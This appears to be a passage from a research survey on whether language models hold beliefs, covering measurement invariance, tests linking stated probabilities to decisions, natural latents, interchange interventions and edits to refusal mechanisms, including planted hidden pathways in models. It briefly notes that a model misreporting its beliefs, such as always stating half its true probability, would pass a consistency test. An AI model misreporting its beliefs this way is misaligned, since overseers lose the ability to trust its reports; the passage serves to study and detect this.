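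0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.37.

The excess of 0.12 is the covariance of the two answers, and it comes entirely from the belief. Among patients the model believes to be ill, both answers are "yes" 72% of the time, which is 0.9 × 0.8, so the two answers are independent within this group. Psychologists call this local independence.

Nobody can sort the patients by belief, because the belief is a latent variable, one that we infer and do not observe. We can still test for it if we have enough questions. In this example, the covariance of answers i and j is 0.25 × δᵢ × δⱼ, where δ is the difference that the belief makes to the rate of "yes". With four questions, it follows that

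cov(1, 2) × cov(3, 4) = cov(1, 3) × cov(2, 4),

because both sides equal 0.25² × δ₁δ₂δ₃δ₄. If questions 3 and 4 both offer bets, and some patients' descriptions make the model reluctant to bet for reasons unrelated to illness, cov(3, 4) changes and the two sides no longer match. One belief is then not enough to explain the answers.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have long had to decide whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in different groups. Sterner, Pargent and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables*, take their definition of measurement invariance from papers by Mellenbergh (1989) and Meredith (1993):

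f(Y | V, C) = f(Y | C).

Here Y stands for the answers, C for the trait and V for some other variable, such as a person's region. This is the invariance condition with the trait as the candidate variable and the group as the environment. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* (Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues, 2014) uses agreeableness as an example. If some questions lead people to give socially desirable answers, two equally agreeable people may answer differently, and the questionnaire then fails the condition.

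Because the trait is unobserved, psychologists cannot compare people with the same value of it. They usually fit a model to each group instead,

Y = τ + λC + error,

and check whether the groups can share the same parameters. Equal slopes λ mean that the trait affects the answers equally strongly in every group. Comparing groups' average levels of the trait also requires equal intercepts τ. If the intercept for a question is 3.5 in one region and 3 in another, equally agreeable people differ by half a point, which a researcher could mistake for a difference in agreeableness. Sterner and colleagues cite a review of 918 such comparisons in two journals, of which only 40 mentioned measurement invariance.

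A failed test does not show why the groups differ. Sterner and colleagues simulated answers in which the slope rose with age, and people in one region were older than in the other. The standard test found that the slopes differed between regions (p = 0.003), although region had no effect of its own. Including age in the model showed that the difference came from age. A comparison of a language model's answers in two languages could mislead in the same way if the prompts in one language were longer.

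### Does a stated probability guide decisions?

A language model can state a probability that a patient is ill, but the number may have nothing to do with how it treats the patient. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test for this. Let θ be the true state, such as whether the patient is ill, and x the evidence the model receives. They consider any agent that chooses its probabilities qₐ of taking each action a so as to maximise

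Σ qₐ × (expected utility of a) − C(q).

The expected utility depends on the agent's belief about θ, and C is a penalty that lets the agent act partly at random or stay close to a default policy. The utilities can be any function of the action and the true state alone. If they could also depend directly on the evidence, they could explain any behaviour, whether or not the agent had a belief.

For every such agent, Yamin and colleagues prove that

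action ⊥ θ | belief.

The evidence enters the formula only through the belief, B, so once B is fixed, so are the probabilities of the actions. Therefore

P(a | B, θ) = qₐ(B) = P(a | B),

and the action carries no further information about the truth. If a model's actions do carry such information once we know its stated probability, that probability cannot be the belief on which an agent of this kind acts.

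This is again the invariance condition, with the true outcome in place of the environment. The true outcome can influence the decision only through the evidence. If the stated probability contains everything the model has learned from the evidence about the outcome, then among cases with the same stated probability, the decision should be unrelated to the outcome. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 200 patients and diagnoses half of them as ill. If 45 of the 100 it diagnoses are ill, but only 15 of the others, the diagnoses help distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, while the stated probability, which is the same for everyone, does not. The stated probability is well calibrated, since 60 of the 200 patients are ill, but it leaves out information the model used in its diagnoses.

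The test detects only omissions related to the outcome. For example, a model that diagnosed patients more often when they visited on a Tuesday would pass if the day were unrelated to illness.

Yamin and colleagues tested language models on four medical tasks, with 200 cases in each and five repetitions per case. Two tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a paediatrician had built for fever and for crying infants. The language models stated a probability in one conversation and decided in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, so that neither answer could influence the other.

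The 95% interval for the estimated conditional mutual information between decision and outcome was entirely above zero in all 16 combinations of model and task. Such estimates tend to be positive even when the true value is zero, so the table gives a more informative measure. It shows the percentage by which squared error on new cases fell when the outcome was predicted from both the stated probability and the decision, rather than from the stated probability alone.

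| | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 |

The improvement was clearly above zero in eight of the 16 combinations, including all four for heart disease. It averaged 15% for Llama-4 Scout, the smallest model, and 5% to 6% for each of the others. For fever and diabetes, the stronger models' decisions added almost nothing to their stated probabilities.

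Yamin and colleagues also recalibrated the stated probabilities to match the observed frequencies of illness, but the estimated dependence rose in 15 of the 16 combinations. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a new one, so patients who shared a probability before still share one afterwards. It can also give several different probabilities the same new value, which loses information.

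### Why independence is not enough

An agent can pass this test without having any beliefs. Yamin and colleagues describe one that picks its action at random and reports a random number as its probability. Because its actions are random, they are independent of the truth given the report. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that actions shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises.

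With three possible actions, the frequency of each action need not steadily rise or fall as the probability of illness rises. A sensible model might defer most often when it is unsure. Let dₐ be how much more valuable action a is when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The condition is that the average of dₐ over the model's choices never falls as the probability of illness rises. In this invented example, dₐ is 0 for ruling out the illness, 0.5 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing it.

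| Stated probability | Rules out | Defers | Diagnoses | Average of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 0.95 |

Nobody knows a model's real utilities, so Yamin and colleagues search for the values of d that maximize the smallest increase between neighbouring rows. Here that maximum is 0.35. A negative maximum would mean that no utilities could explain the choices.

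The result was clearly positive in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others the interval included zero, and Llama-4 Scout violated the condition on the fever task. Choices that never change also never move in the wrong direction, so only a positive result rules out an agent that acts at random.

Data of this kind can test nothing beyond these two conditions. Yamin and colleagues prove that if both hold, some agent that really holds the stated beliefs would produce the same data. They compare passing the test to a failure to falsify the report, and note that a deceptive model could pass. For example, a model that always stated half its true probability would pass. Its true belief could be recovered from the stated one, so the independence would hold, and its actions would still move in the right direction.

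As a further check, Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probabilities again, but told the models that their answers would be scored using squared error. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the typical change was 0.07, no larger than the variation from repeating the original question. For Llama-4 Scout it was 0.22, more than twice the variation from repetition, so its answers depend too much on framing to be a good measure of a single underlying belief.

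### One variable behind sixteen responses

Yamin and colleagues treat one stated number as the belief and test it. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) instead treat the belief as a latent variable that every response reflects imperfectly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average outcome.

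For each case they collected 16 responses in separate conversations.

- Three were judgements of probability: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges.
- One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Twelve were decisions with stated terms. Four gave a probability above which to act, four offered a bet, and four gave the relative costs of the two possible errors.

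The last twelve form matched sets. Someone who maximises the expected result will make the same decisions whether they are told to act when the probability is at least 20%, offered a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, or told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm.

The model of the responses has one variable, z, between 0 and 1 for each case. Given z, the 16 responses are independent. The stated number varies around z, and the probability of a "yes" to decision j follows

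log odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log odds of z), with βⱼ > 0.

Suppose that β is 2 and that the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no" when z is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. At z = 1/3 the odds are twice as high, so the odds of a "yes" are 2² = 4 to 1, or 80%. At z = 1/9 they are half as high, and the probability of a "yes" is 20%. Without restrictions like these on the functions that turn z into responses, a single number could encode any behaviour, just as a predicate with hundreds of levels could identify individual prompts.

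To test the model, Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the judgements. They measured accuracy by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank correctly, which is 0.5 for guessing. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower.

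Allowing a more complicated relationship between z and each response did not improve the model's predictions, and neither did adding a second latent variable. The second result is evidence for local independence, because a second variable should have improved the predictions if a separate tendency, such as a case-by-case reluctance to bet, had linked some of the responses.

### Transfer to new framings and domains

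The basic model allows each prompt its own α and β, so it does not require the framing to be irrelevant. A model that always demanded a higher probability before accepting a bet could fit it perfectly. In psychometric terms, the intercept would differ between framings. A stricter version gives all the decisions with stated terms the same α and β:

log odds of "yes" = α + β × (log odds of z − log odds of the stated threshold).

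Smolin and Wilder fitted this version to two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the three domains, then combined both tests. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than predictions from a version fitted to the same setting.

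The estimated thresholds help explain this. For GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, they were close to the thresholds in its instructions in all three framings. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was framed as a bet. Their decisions still varied with z within each framing, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not convert them into probabilities consistently.

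Capable models may produce these results simply by working out a probability in writing each time. All the prompts asked for reasoning before the answer, and a model that estimated a 25% risk and then compared it with the stated threshold would show this pattern. The belief would then be partly in the text the model wrote, not only in its activations.

An experiment by Smolin and Wilder supports the idea that beliefs form partly during a conversation. They had two models reason about a patient's case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation between answers about the same case came from differences in the reasoning, so two conversations with the same model can end in different beliefs about the same patient.

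### Why the results are compatible

Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities leave out information that decisions reveal, while Smolin and Wilder found that one variable accounts for most of what capable models do. The results differ partly because the studies hold different things fixed. Yamin and colleagues condition on a single stated probability, which is a noisy measurement of the belief, whereas Smolin and Wilder condition on an estimate that combines all 16 responses.

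As in the refusal example, a true cause can fail the test if it is measured noisily. Suppose a model believes that one patient has a 20% chance of being ill and another has a 40% chance, but states 30% for both. It is more likely to diagnose the second patient, who is also more likely to be ill. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so differences in the model's reasoning between the two would have the same effect.

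Smolin and Wilder's own data are consistent with this. For the best models, predictions from the single stated number achieve over 90% of the above-chance accuracy of predictions from the other responses combined. The number is therefore a good but imperfect summary of the belief, and a sensitive test can detect what it misses.

They also measured how much a decision still reveals about the outcome once their estimate of z is fixed. Let π be the probability of a "yes" at a given z, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the frequencies of the outcome after a "yes" and after a "no". The measure is

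average of π(1 − π) × |μ₁ − μ₀|, divided by the overall frequency of the outcome.

In the earlier example of 200 patients, π was 0.5, the frequencies were 45% and 15%, and the overall frequency of the outcome was 30%. The measure is therefore 0.25 × 0.30 / 0.30, or 25%. Smolin and Wilder found average values below 5% for highly capable models. In the example, a value of 5% would correspond to frequencies of 33% and 27%.

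However, the measure can also be small because a model is decisive. If it answers "yes" 95% of the time at a given z, π(1 − π) is only 0.0475, and even a 30-point difference in the outcome would give a value just under 5%. Capable models do tend more towards such sharp thresholds. The estimate of z also uses the decision under test, which could hide some of the dependence. The low values show that decisions add little information about the outcome on average, but not that the belief contains all the model's information about it.

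The studies also used different models and tasks, so part of the difference may come from progress between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6.

### Natural latents

Different latent variables can explain the same responses, so it is unclear whether z is a real feature of the model or the investigator's choice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two observers who make the same predictions but use different latent variables can translate between them. They consider two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, and a latent variable Λ that satisfies two conditions.

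- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. Two distant parts of the gas are independent given the temperature, and an observer could work out the temperature from either part.

The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Once a mediator's value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but each still determines the redundant variable, so the value computed from X₁ always equals the value computed from X₂. Independent quantities that are always equal cannot vary, so the redundant variable has a single value for each value of the mediator.

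Suppose one observer, Alice, uses a natural latent, and another, Bob, uses any variable that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once it is known. Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines Alice's. If both use natural latents, each determines the other, and the two variables differ only in how their values are labelled. Conversely, if Alice's variable is a function of every mediator Bob might choose, it must be redundant. X₁ is a mediator, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, and X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

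An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that shared value is known. This is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions of their results that allow small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost determines the majority side in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The bias must then also almost determine the majority side in the first batch.

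If X₁ is the environment and X₂ is the behaviour, the mediation condition is the same as the invariance condition. Redundancy would be unhelpful in that setting. With two prompt families, a candidate whose value depends only on the family would either have the same value throughout or a different value in each family, with no overlap.

The theory fits better when X₁ and X₂ are two groups of responses, such as Smolin and Wilder's probability judgements and decisions. Their model assumes mediation, and their predictions in both directions test something like redundancy, since each group must contain enough information about z to predict the other. So for capable models, z is a rough candidate for a natural latent. Any guarantee would be loose, because a single "yes" or "no" could not determine z, and explaining 60% to 90% of the variance is well short of determining a variable almost exactly.

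Even an exact natural latent need not be a separate variable inside the network. The responses came from separate conversations about the same case, so they are independent given the full description of the case. This makes the description a mediator, and the theorem implies only that it determines z. The theorem likewise implies that the complete activations of a layer that separates the case from the answer determine z. It does not guarantee that the network calculates z once and uses it for every response.

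### Summary or cause

A variable that investigators infer from outputs may summarise behaviour without causing it. Psychologists have disputed whether this is true of traits. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 passage in which the statistician Brian Everitt complains that researchers name a factor and then treat it as having a reality of its own. On this view, verbal ability is only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests.

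Borsboom (2006) makes a related point about principal components, which are weighted sums of test scores. The scores determine the sum, so the sum cannot cause them. Similarly, we could count how many of the 13 decisions a model answered with "yes". The count would predict each decision quite well, but it need not exist anywhere in the model.

Local independence is some evidence that a variable is more than a summary of the responses. *Toward a causal interpretation of the common factor model* argues that a causal reading justifies assuming local independence, because a common cause explains why the responses should become independent once that cause is fixed, while a weighted sum of the responses does not. But a pattern close to local independence can also arise without a shared internal variable. Suppose a network has separate circuits for stating probabilities, accepting bets and recommending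 tests, and each adds up the patient's age, blood pressure and other risk factors with the same weights. One variable then predicts all the responses, although the network calculates it three times and no single copy affects them all.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that latent variable models make sense only if the variables are real, but that a model of differences between people does not describe what happens inside any one person. The same limit applies to z, which Smolin and Wilder estimate from differences between cases. The fact that z predicts which patients a model will screen does not show how the model decides about any one patient.

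Interpretationists reply that the objection sets too strict a requirement. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), whom Smolin and Wilder quote, summarise the interpretationist view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If so, having a belief consists in being successfully predicted in this way, rather than in some further fact for which prediction is indirect evidence. Three circuits that always agree would then serve as well as one. We attribute beliefs to other people on similar grounds, without first examining their brains.

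Smolin and Wilder do not commit to this view, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They argue that the behavioural approach is useful either way, because it specifies what researchers who study activations should look for.

The interpretationist reply answers whether a model has beliefs, but not which internal variable causes its behaviour. The two accounts of the network also differ in what should happen when someone alters it. If the responses share a variable, changing it should shift the stated probability, the bets and the recommendations together. If they come from three separate circuits, changing one circuit should shift only the responses that depend on it, even if the circuits' outputs had always been consistent before.

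## Checking the candidate by intervention

An investigator who can edit a network's activations can change a suspected variable directly and see which responses change with it. The investigator may still need to compare environments, because an edit shows what the variable can do, which may not explain why the behaviour differs between them.

Suppose that switching on an internal signal, W, raises the refusal rate by 60 points in both family A and family B. W is then a cause of refusal, but if it is normally on for 5% of the requests in each family, it explains none of the 48-point gap between them. In Haavelmo's terms, W has a large potential influence but no factual influence on the gap. Comparing requests with the same value of W across the two families would reveal this, because the gap would remain.

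Comparison cannot separate the judgement of harm from a perfect proxy, such as the mention of a weapon, but an edit can. If the judgement causes refusal, raising it while the model reads a question about gardening should make the model refuse, even though the question does not mention a weapon.

Comparing refusal rates can also show whether the two methods agree. If the judgement causes refusal and no hidden common cause affects both, forcing the judgement to "harmful" should produce the same 90% refusal rate as for requests the model already judges harmful. If the edited rate is only 60%, either the judgement is not the whole explanation or the edit changed only part of the judgement.

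### One edit, step by step

Causal abstraction is a definition of what it takes for a network to carry out a simpler causal model. An alignment assigns part of the network's activations to each variable in the simple model, with a rule, τ, for translating activations into values. The simple model, H, abstracts the network, L, if every intervention i on the aligned parts and every input x satisfy

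τ(L with i, run on x) = H with τ(i), run on τ(x).

In other words, editing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and editing the simple model.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two neurons:

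h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are true. In the simple model, V₁ copies the first input, V₂ copies the second, and the output is true if V₁ and V₂ are both true. An obvious alignment pairs V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. An interchange intervention tests this alignment with two inputs, a source and a base.

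1. Run the network on the source, (1, 1), and record h₁ = 0.60.
2. Run it on the base, (0, 1). Here h₁ = −0.34 and h₂ = 0.94, and the answer is "false".
3. Run the base again with h₁ replaced by 0.60. The sum is 1.54, so the answer is still "false".
4. Make the same replacement in the simple model. V₁ changes from false to true, V₂ is already true, and the answer becomes "true".

The two answers disagree, so this alignment is wrong. The reason is that each neuron carries information about both inputs. Rotating the pair of neurons by 20 degrees separates them:

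y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

Replacing y₁ instead of h₁ in step 3 gives y₁ = y₂ = 1. Rotating back gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, and the network outputs "true", as the simple model predicts. With this alignment, every interchange intervention succeeds.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of edits after which the network gives the predicted output. This score can be high even when the alignment is bad. Only four of the 16 possible edits to V₁ should change the output, so edits that did nothing would score 75%. The first alignment gets 15 of the 16 right, or 94%, but only three of the four that should change the output. Investigators should therefore also report accuracy on the edits that should change the output.

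In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, finds one by gradient descent. It changes the base activations r to

r_base + P(r_source − r_base),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. It then adjusts those directions, leaving the network's weights alone, until the edited network gives the simple model's answers as often as possible.

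The search was applied to a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), looking at the weights of such a network gives no insight into its algorithm. The search nevertheless found an alignment with 100% accuracy for a model that compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results.

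An alignment can score perfectly even when the variable is mislabelled. In a second task, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another, and the search found a perfect alignment for the variable "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". Further analysis showed that the aligned part of the activations represented the identities of the two words separately, but not the relation between them.

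### Predicting success in new circumstances

An alignment that captures how a network solves a task should also help predict when the network will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and taking the causal variables from earlier research. For each task, they made two new settings that changed details irrelevant to the solution and lowered the model's accuracy.

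| Task | Causal variable | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Name the person whom a sentence mentions only once | Position of that name | Chinese names; reworded prompt |
| Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Whether it passes each bound | Another currency; typing errors |
| Name the country of a city | The country | Prompt in another language; examples from one country only |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Position of the answer | New option labels; an added option claiming that A is correct |
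| Hide all knowledge of Harry Potter, as instructed | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; reworded prompt |

The task was to predict whether each of the model's answers was right. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

Their first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the causal variable is realised. It takes the part of the activations aligned with the variable, V, from a new input and inserts it into many inputs that the model has already answered correctly. In the simplest case, the score is how often these edited runs give the answer that the model gave to the new input. If B stands for everything in the activations apart from V, this estimates

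P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B).

A low score suggests that something other than V determined the answer. The second method, value probing, trains a classifier to predict the value of V from the activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. The activations for an unusual input may lie between those for familiar values of V or far from all of them, and either should lower the confidence.

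For comparison, the researchers used the model's confidence in the words it produced and probes trained on examples of right and wrong answers. They trained one probe on the activations at the last symbol of the prompt and another on the background activations, B. They trained a third on the causal variable, to separate the benefit of the variable from that of the method.

On new inputs from the original distribution, causal variables had only a small advantage. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.999 on the names task, compared with 0.935 for the model's confidence, but on the Harry Potter task it scored 0.919, lower than the 0.940 for the probe on the last symbol. The table shows one new setting for each task, with the best version of each method.

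| Method | Prices, new currency | Chinese names | Cities, one-country examples | Exam, added option | Harry Potter, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.631 | 0.767 | 0.739 | 0.770 | 0.739 |
| Probe, background | 0.556 | 0.541 | 0.837 | 0.698 | 0.660 |
| Probe, last symbol | 0.627 | 0.607 | 0.858 | 0.694 | 0.648 |
| Probe, causal variable | 0.693 | 0.806 | 0.917 | 0.694 | 0.650 |
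| Value probing | 0.777 | 0.611 | 0.652 | 0.774 | 0.649 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.856 | 0.997 | 0.931 | 0.810 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation ranked first in eight of the ten new settings and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. Value probing was much less reliable. The result for refusal was weaker than average. In the reworded Harry Potter task, counterfactual simulation beat the model's confidence by less than the standard deviation of the result, and a probe on the causal variable did no better than the other probes.

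The city task shows a gradual change most clearly. The model's accuracy was 89% when the examples in the prompt all came from Vietnam and 72% when they all came from Suriname. Across seven such countries, the best confidence score's AUC dropped from 0.933 to 0.739, while the AUC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947.

The likely explanation is the idea behind invariant prediction. The link between a causal variable and the output is part of the network's computation, so a new kind of prompt is less likely to break it. Alignments with higher interchange intervention accuracy also tended to predict correctness better, at least until that accuracy approached 100%. Some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computed them correctly whether or not its final answer was right.

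This is still not a test of Y ⊥ E | Z, because an AUC depends only on how cases rank within one environment. Suppose half the cases in each environment have a high reading, and the model is right for 90% of high readings and 30% of low ones in the first environment, but for 70% and 10% in the second. The AUC is 0.81 in both, yet accuracy at each reading differs by 20 percentage points between environments, so the invariance condition fails. The test sets also contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and choosing cases by their outcome changes the rates that an invariance test compares.

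Predicting whether an answer is correct is also different from predicting the model's behaviour. If the model confidently places a city in the wrong country and names that country, the edited runs will repeat the error and counterfactual simulation will give the answer a high score. This would be evidence against the method as a predictor of correctness, but it would be consistent with the claim that the internal variable causes the answer.

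### What each kind of evidence supports

Researchers often describe these results in stronger terms than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues follow Pearl in separating claims about observations, interventions and counterfactuals, and argue that each kind needs different evidence. They use refusal as an example.

| Kind of claim | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
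|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do these activations predict refusal? | An observer can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer produces refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing them change the refusal rate? | Editing the layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new ways of tricking the model |
| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked for this prompt | Whether it would work for other prompts |

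An edit's average effect on the refusal rate does not show what it does to a particular prompt. If the rate rises from 26% to 60%, the model might be refusing 40% of all prompts that it used to answer and answering 6% that it used to refuse. If the software always picks the most probable word, the investigator can see the effect on one prompt by running it again with the edit. Even then, whether the model would have complied without a particular component depends on what else stays fixed, because other components might take over.

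Showing that a component is sufficient for refusal doesn't show that it is necessary. Joshi and colleagues recommend both inserting the component's normal activity where it is missing and disrupting it where it is present. Neither experiment proves that the component is the only route to refusal.

They also examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the inside of models. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, such as a claim that a component "encodes" a concept, based on an experiment that measured average effects. This figure measures ambiguity more than error, because they judged a claim's strength partly from common verbs, which many researchers use loosely.

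The invariance test uses observations from several environments and, under the assumptions given earlier, can support a claim about intervention. Editing the internal variable tests that claim directly. Some researchers would skip the causal argument and judge a method by its results on a practical task that stands in for the real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the task but fail on the real goal. Changing the environment is one way to rule them out.

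### Edits that disturb other features

A network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked out the consequences for editing. Suppose each feature k has a direction fₖ of length 1, and an investigator moves the activations a distance δ along fⱼ. The reading of every other feature then changes by

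δ × ⟨fₖ, fⱼ⟩,

where ⟨fₖ, fⱼ⟩ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the directions for "harmful" and "violent" have a cosine of 0.3, raising the first by 10 raises the second by 3. An increase in refusals might then come from either. Miller and colleagues prove that the average error in the output after an edit has an upper bound that rises with δ² and with the average squared overlap.

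Some overlap is unavoidable. With d features in m dimensions, the Welch bound implies that changing one feature by δ disturbs the others by amounts whose squares add up, on average, to at least (d/m − 1)δ². With ten times as many features as dimensions, that total is at least 9δ², although each individual disturbance may be tiny.

Miller and colleagues reduced the overlap by changing the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features, inserted it halfway through the Gemma 2 2B model, and fine-tuned the rest of the model around it. They then swapped the features for 12 men's names in 30 arithmetic problems, which gave 3,960 edits. The model used the new name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one, and its accuracy at arithmetic did not change significantly.

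Two other measures of interference also improved, but only slightly, under the strongest penalty, and weaker penalties often made them worse. The test was fairly easy, because the name in a problem has no effect on the right answer. A judgement of harm would be harder to isolate because it influences much of what a model writes. And since the method retrains the model, the easier-to-edit network it produces may differ from the one whose behaviour the investigator wanted to explain.

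### Edits that use the wrong mechanism

A second problem is that an edit can produce the predicted answer by putting the network into a state that it never normally reaches. In the small "and" network, setting h₁ to 1.34 on the input (0, 1) makes the network answer "true", as the simple model predicts for a change in V₁. But no real input gives h₁ a value above 0.94.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common kinds of edit often produce abnormal activations. This is harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part. But it can also activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the edit then succeeds for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works.

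In a real network, nobody knows which edits succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to edits. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which edits had depended on them. They made about 1.4 million edits in total.

Measuring how far an edit moved the activations from their normal values did not identify misleading edits. In a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than guessing, because the misleading edits were often closer to normal than the others. Liu and Chen's own test repeats the edited run while keeping each later neuron in the network within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the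 decision disappears. The test reached AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When only the combination of their values was abnormal, the AUCs fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version of the test did better in most of those cases.

Distributed alignment search was especially prone to the problem. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of its successful edits relied mainly on planted pathways when these were of the detectable kinds. The search rewards any direction that produces the right output, whether or not it works through the normal mechanism. In GPT-2, the smallest model, penalising abnormal activity in later layers cut the share of edits relying mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

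Planted pathways may mislead the search more easily than anything in an ordinary network. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on neurons taking values outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one task when Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from the search. These checks could not detect unusual combinations of individually normal values, so the true shares may be higher.

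### Edits that work only on some prompts

An edit may also depend on the kind of prompt used to develop it. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as "is the opposite of", in four models. They presented each relation as open questions in English and in another language, and as multiple-choice questions.

Two methods selected attention heads, small components that move information between positions in the text. One picked the heads whose activity most improved the answer when inserted into a disrupted prompt. The other picked the heads whose activity for the same relation was most similar across formats. In each of the four models, the two methods' top five heads had none in common.

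Adding each group's summed output to a new prompt showed the difference between the groups. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to continue "salty" with either its French translation or its English opposite. The table shows how much each addition raised the probability of "sweet", or of another symbol if that symbol's probability rose most.

| Source of the added activity | Heads chosen for causal effect | Heads chosen for stability |
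|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions, French | Start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The first group carries a mixture of the relation and the format, but an investigator who tested it only on English questions would conclude that it represents "opposite". The second group transfers better, although its effects were usually smaller when the formats matched.

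The title overstates the separation, because the stable heads did influence the output when added together. The causal test examined one head at a time, so it could have missed heads that act jointly. The study also tested only the first of the two kinds of invariance described earlier, whether a representation stays the same across formats.

### Can any network carry out any algorithm?

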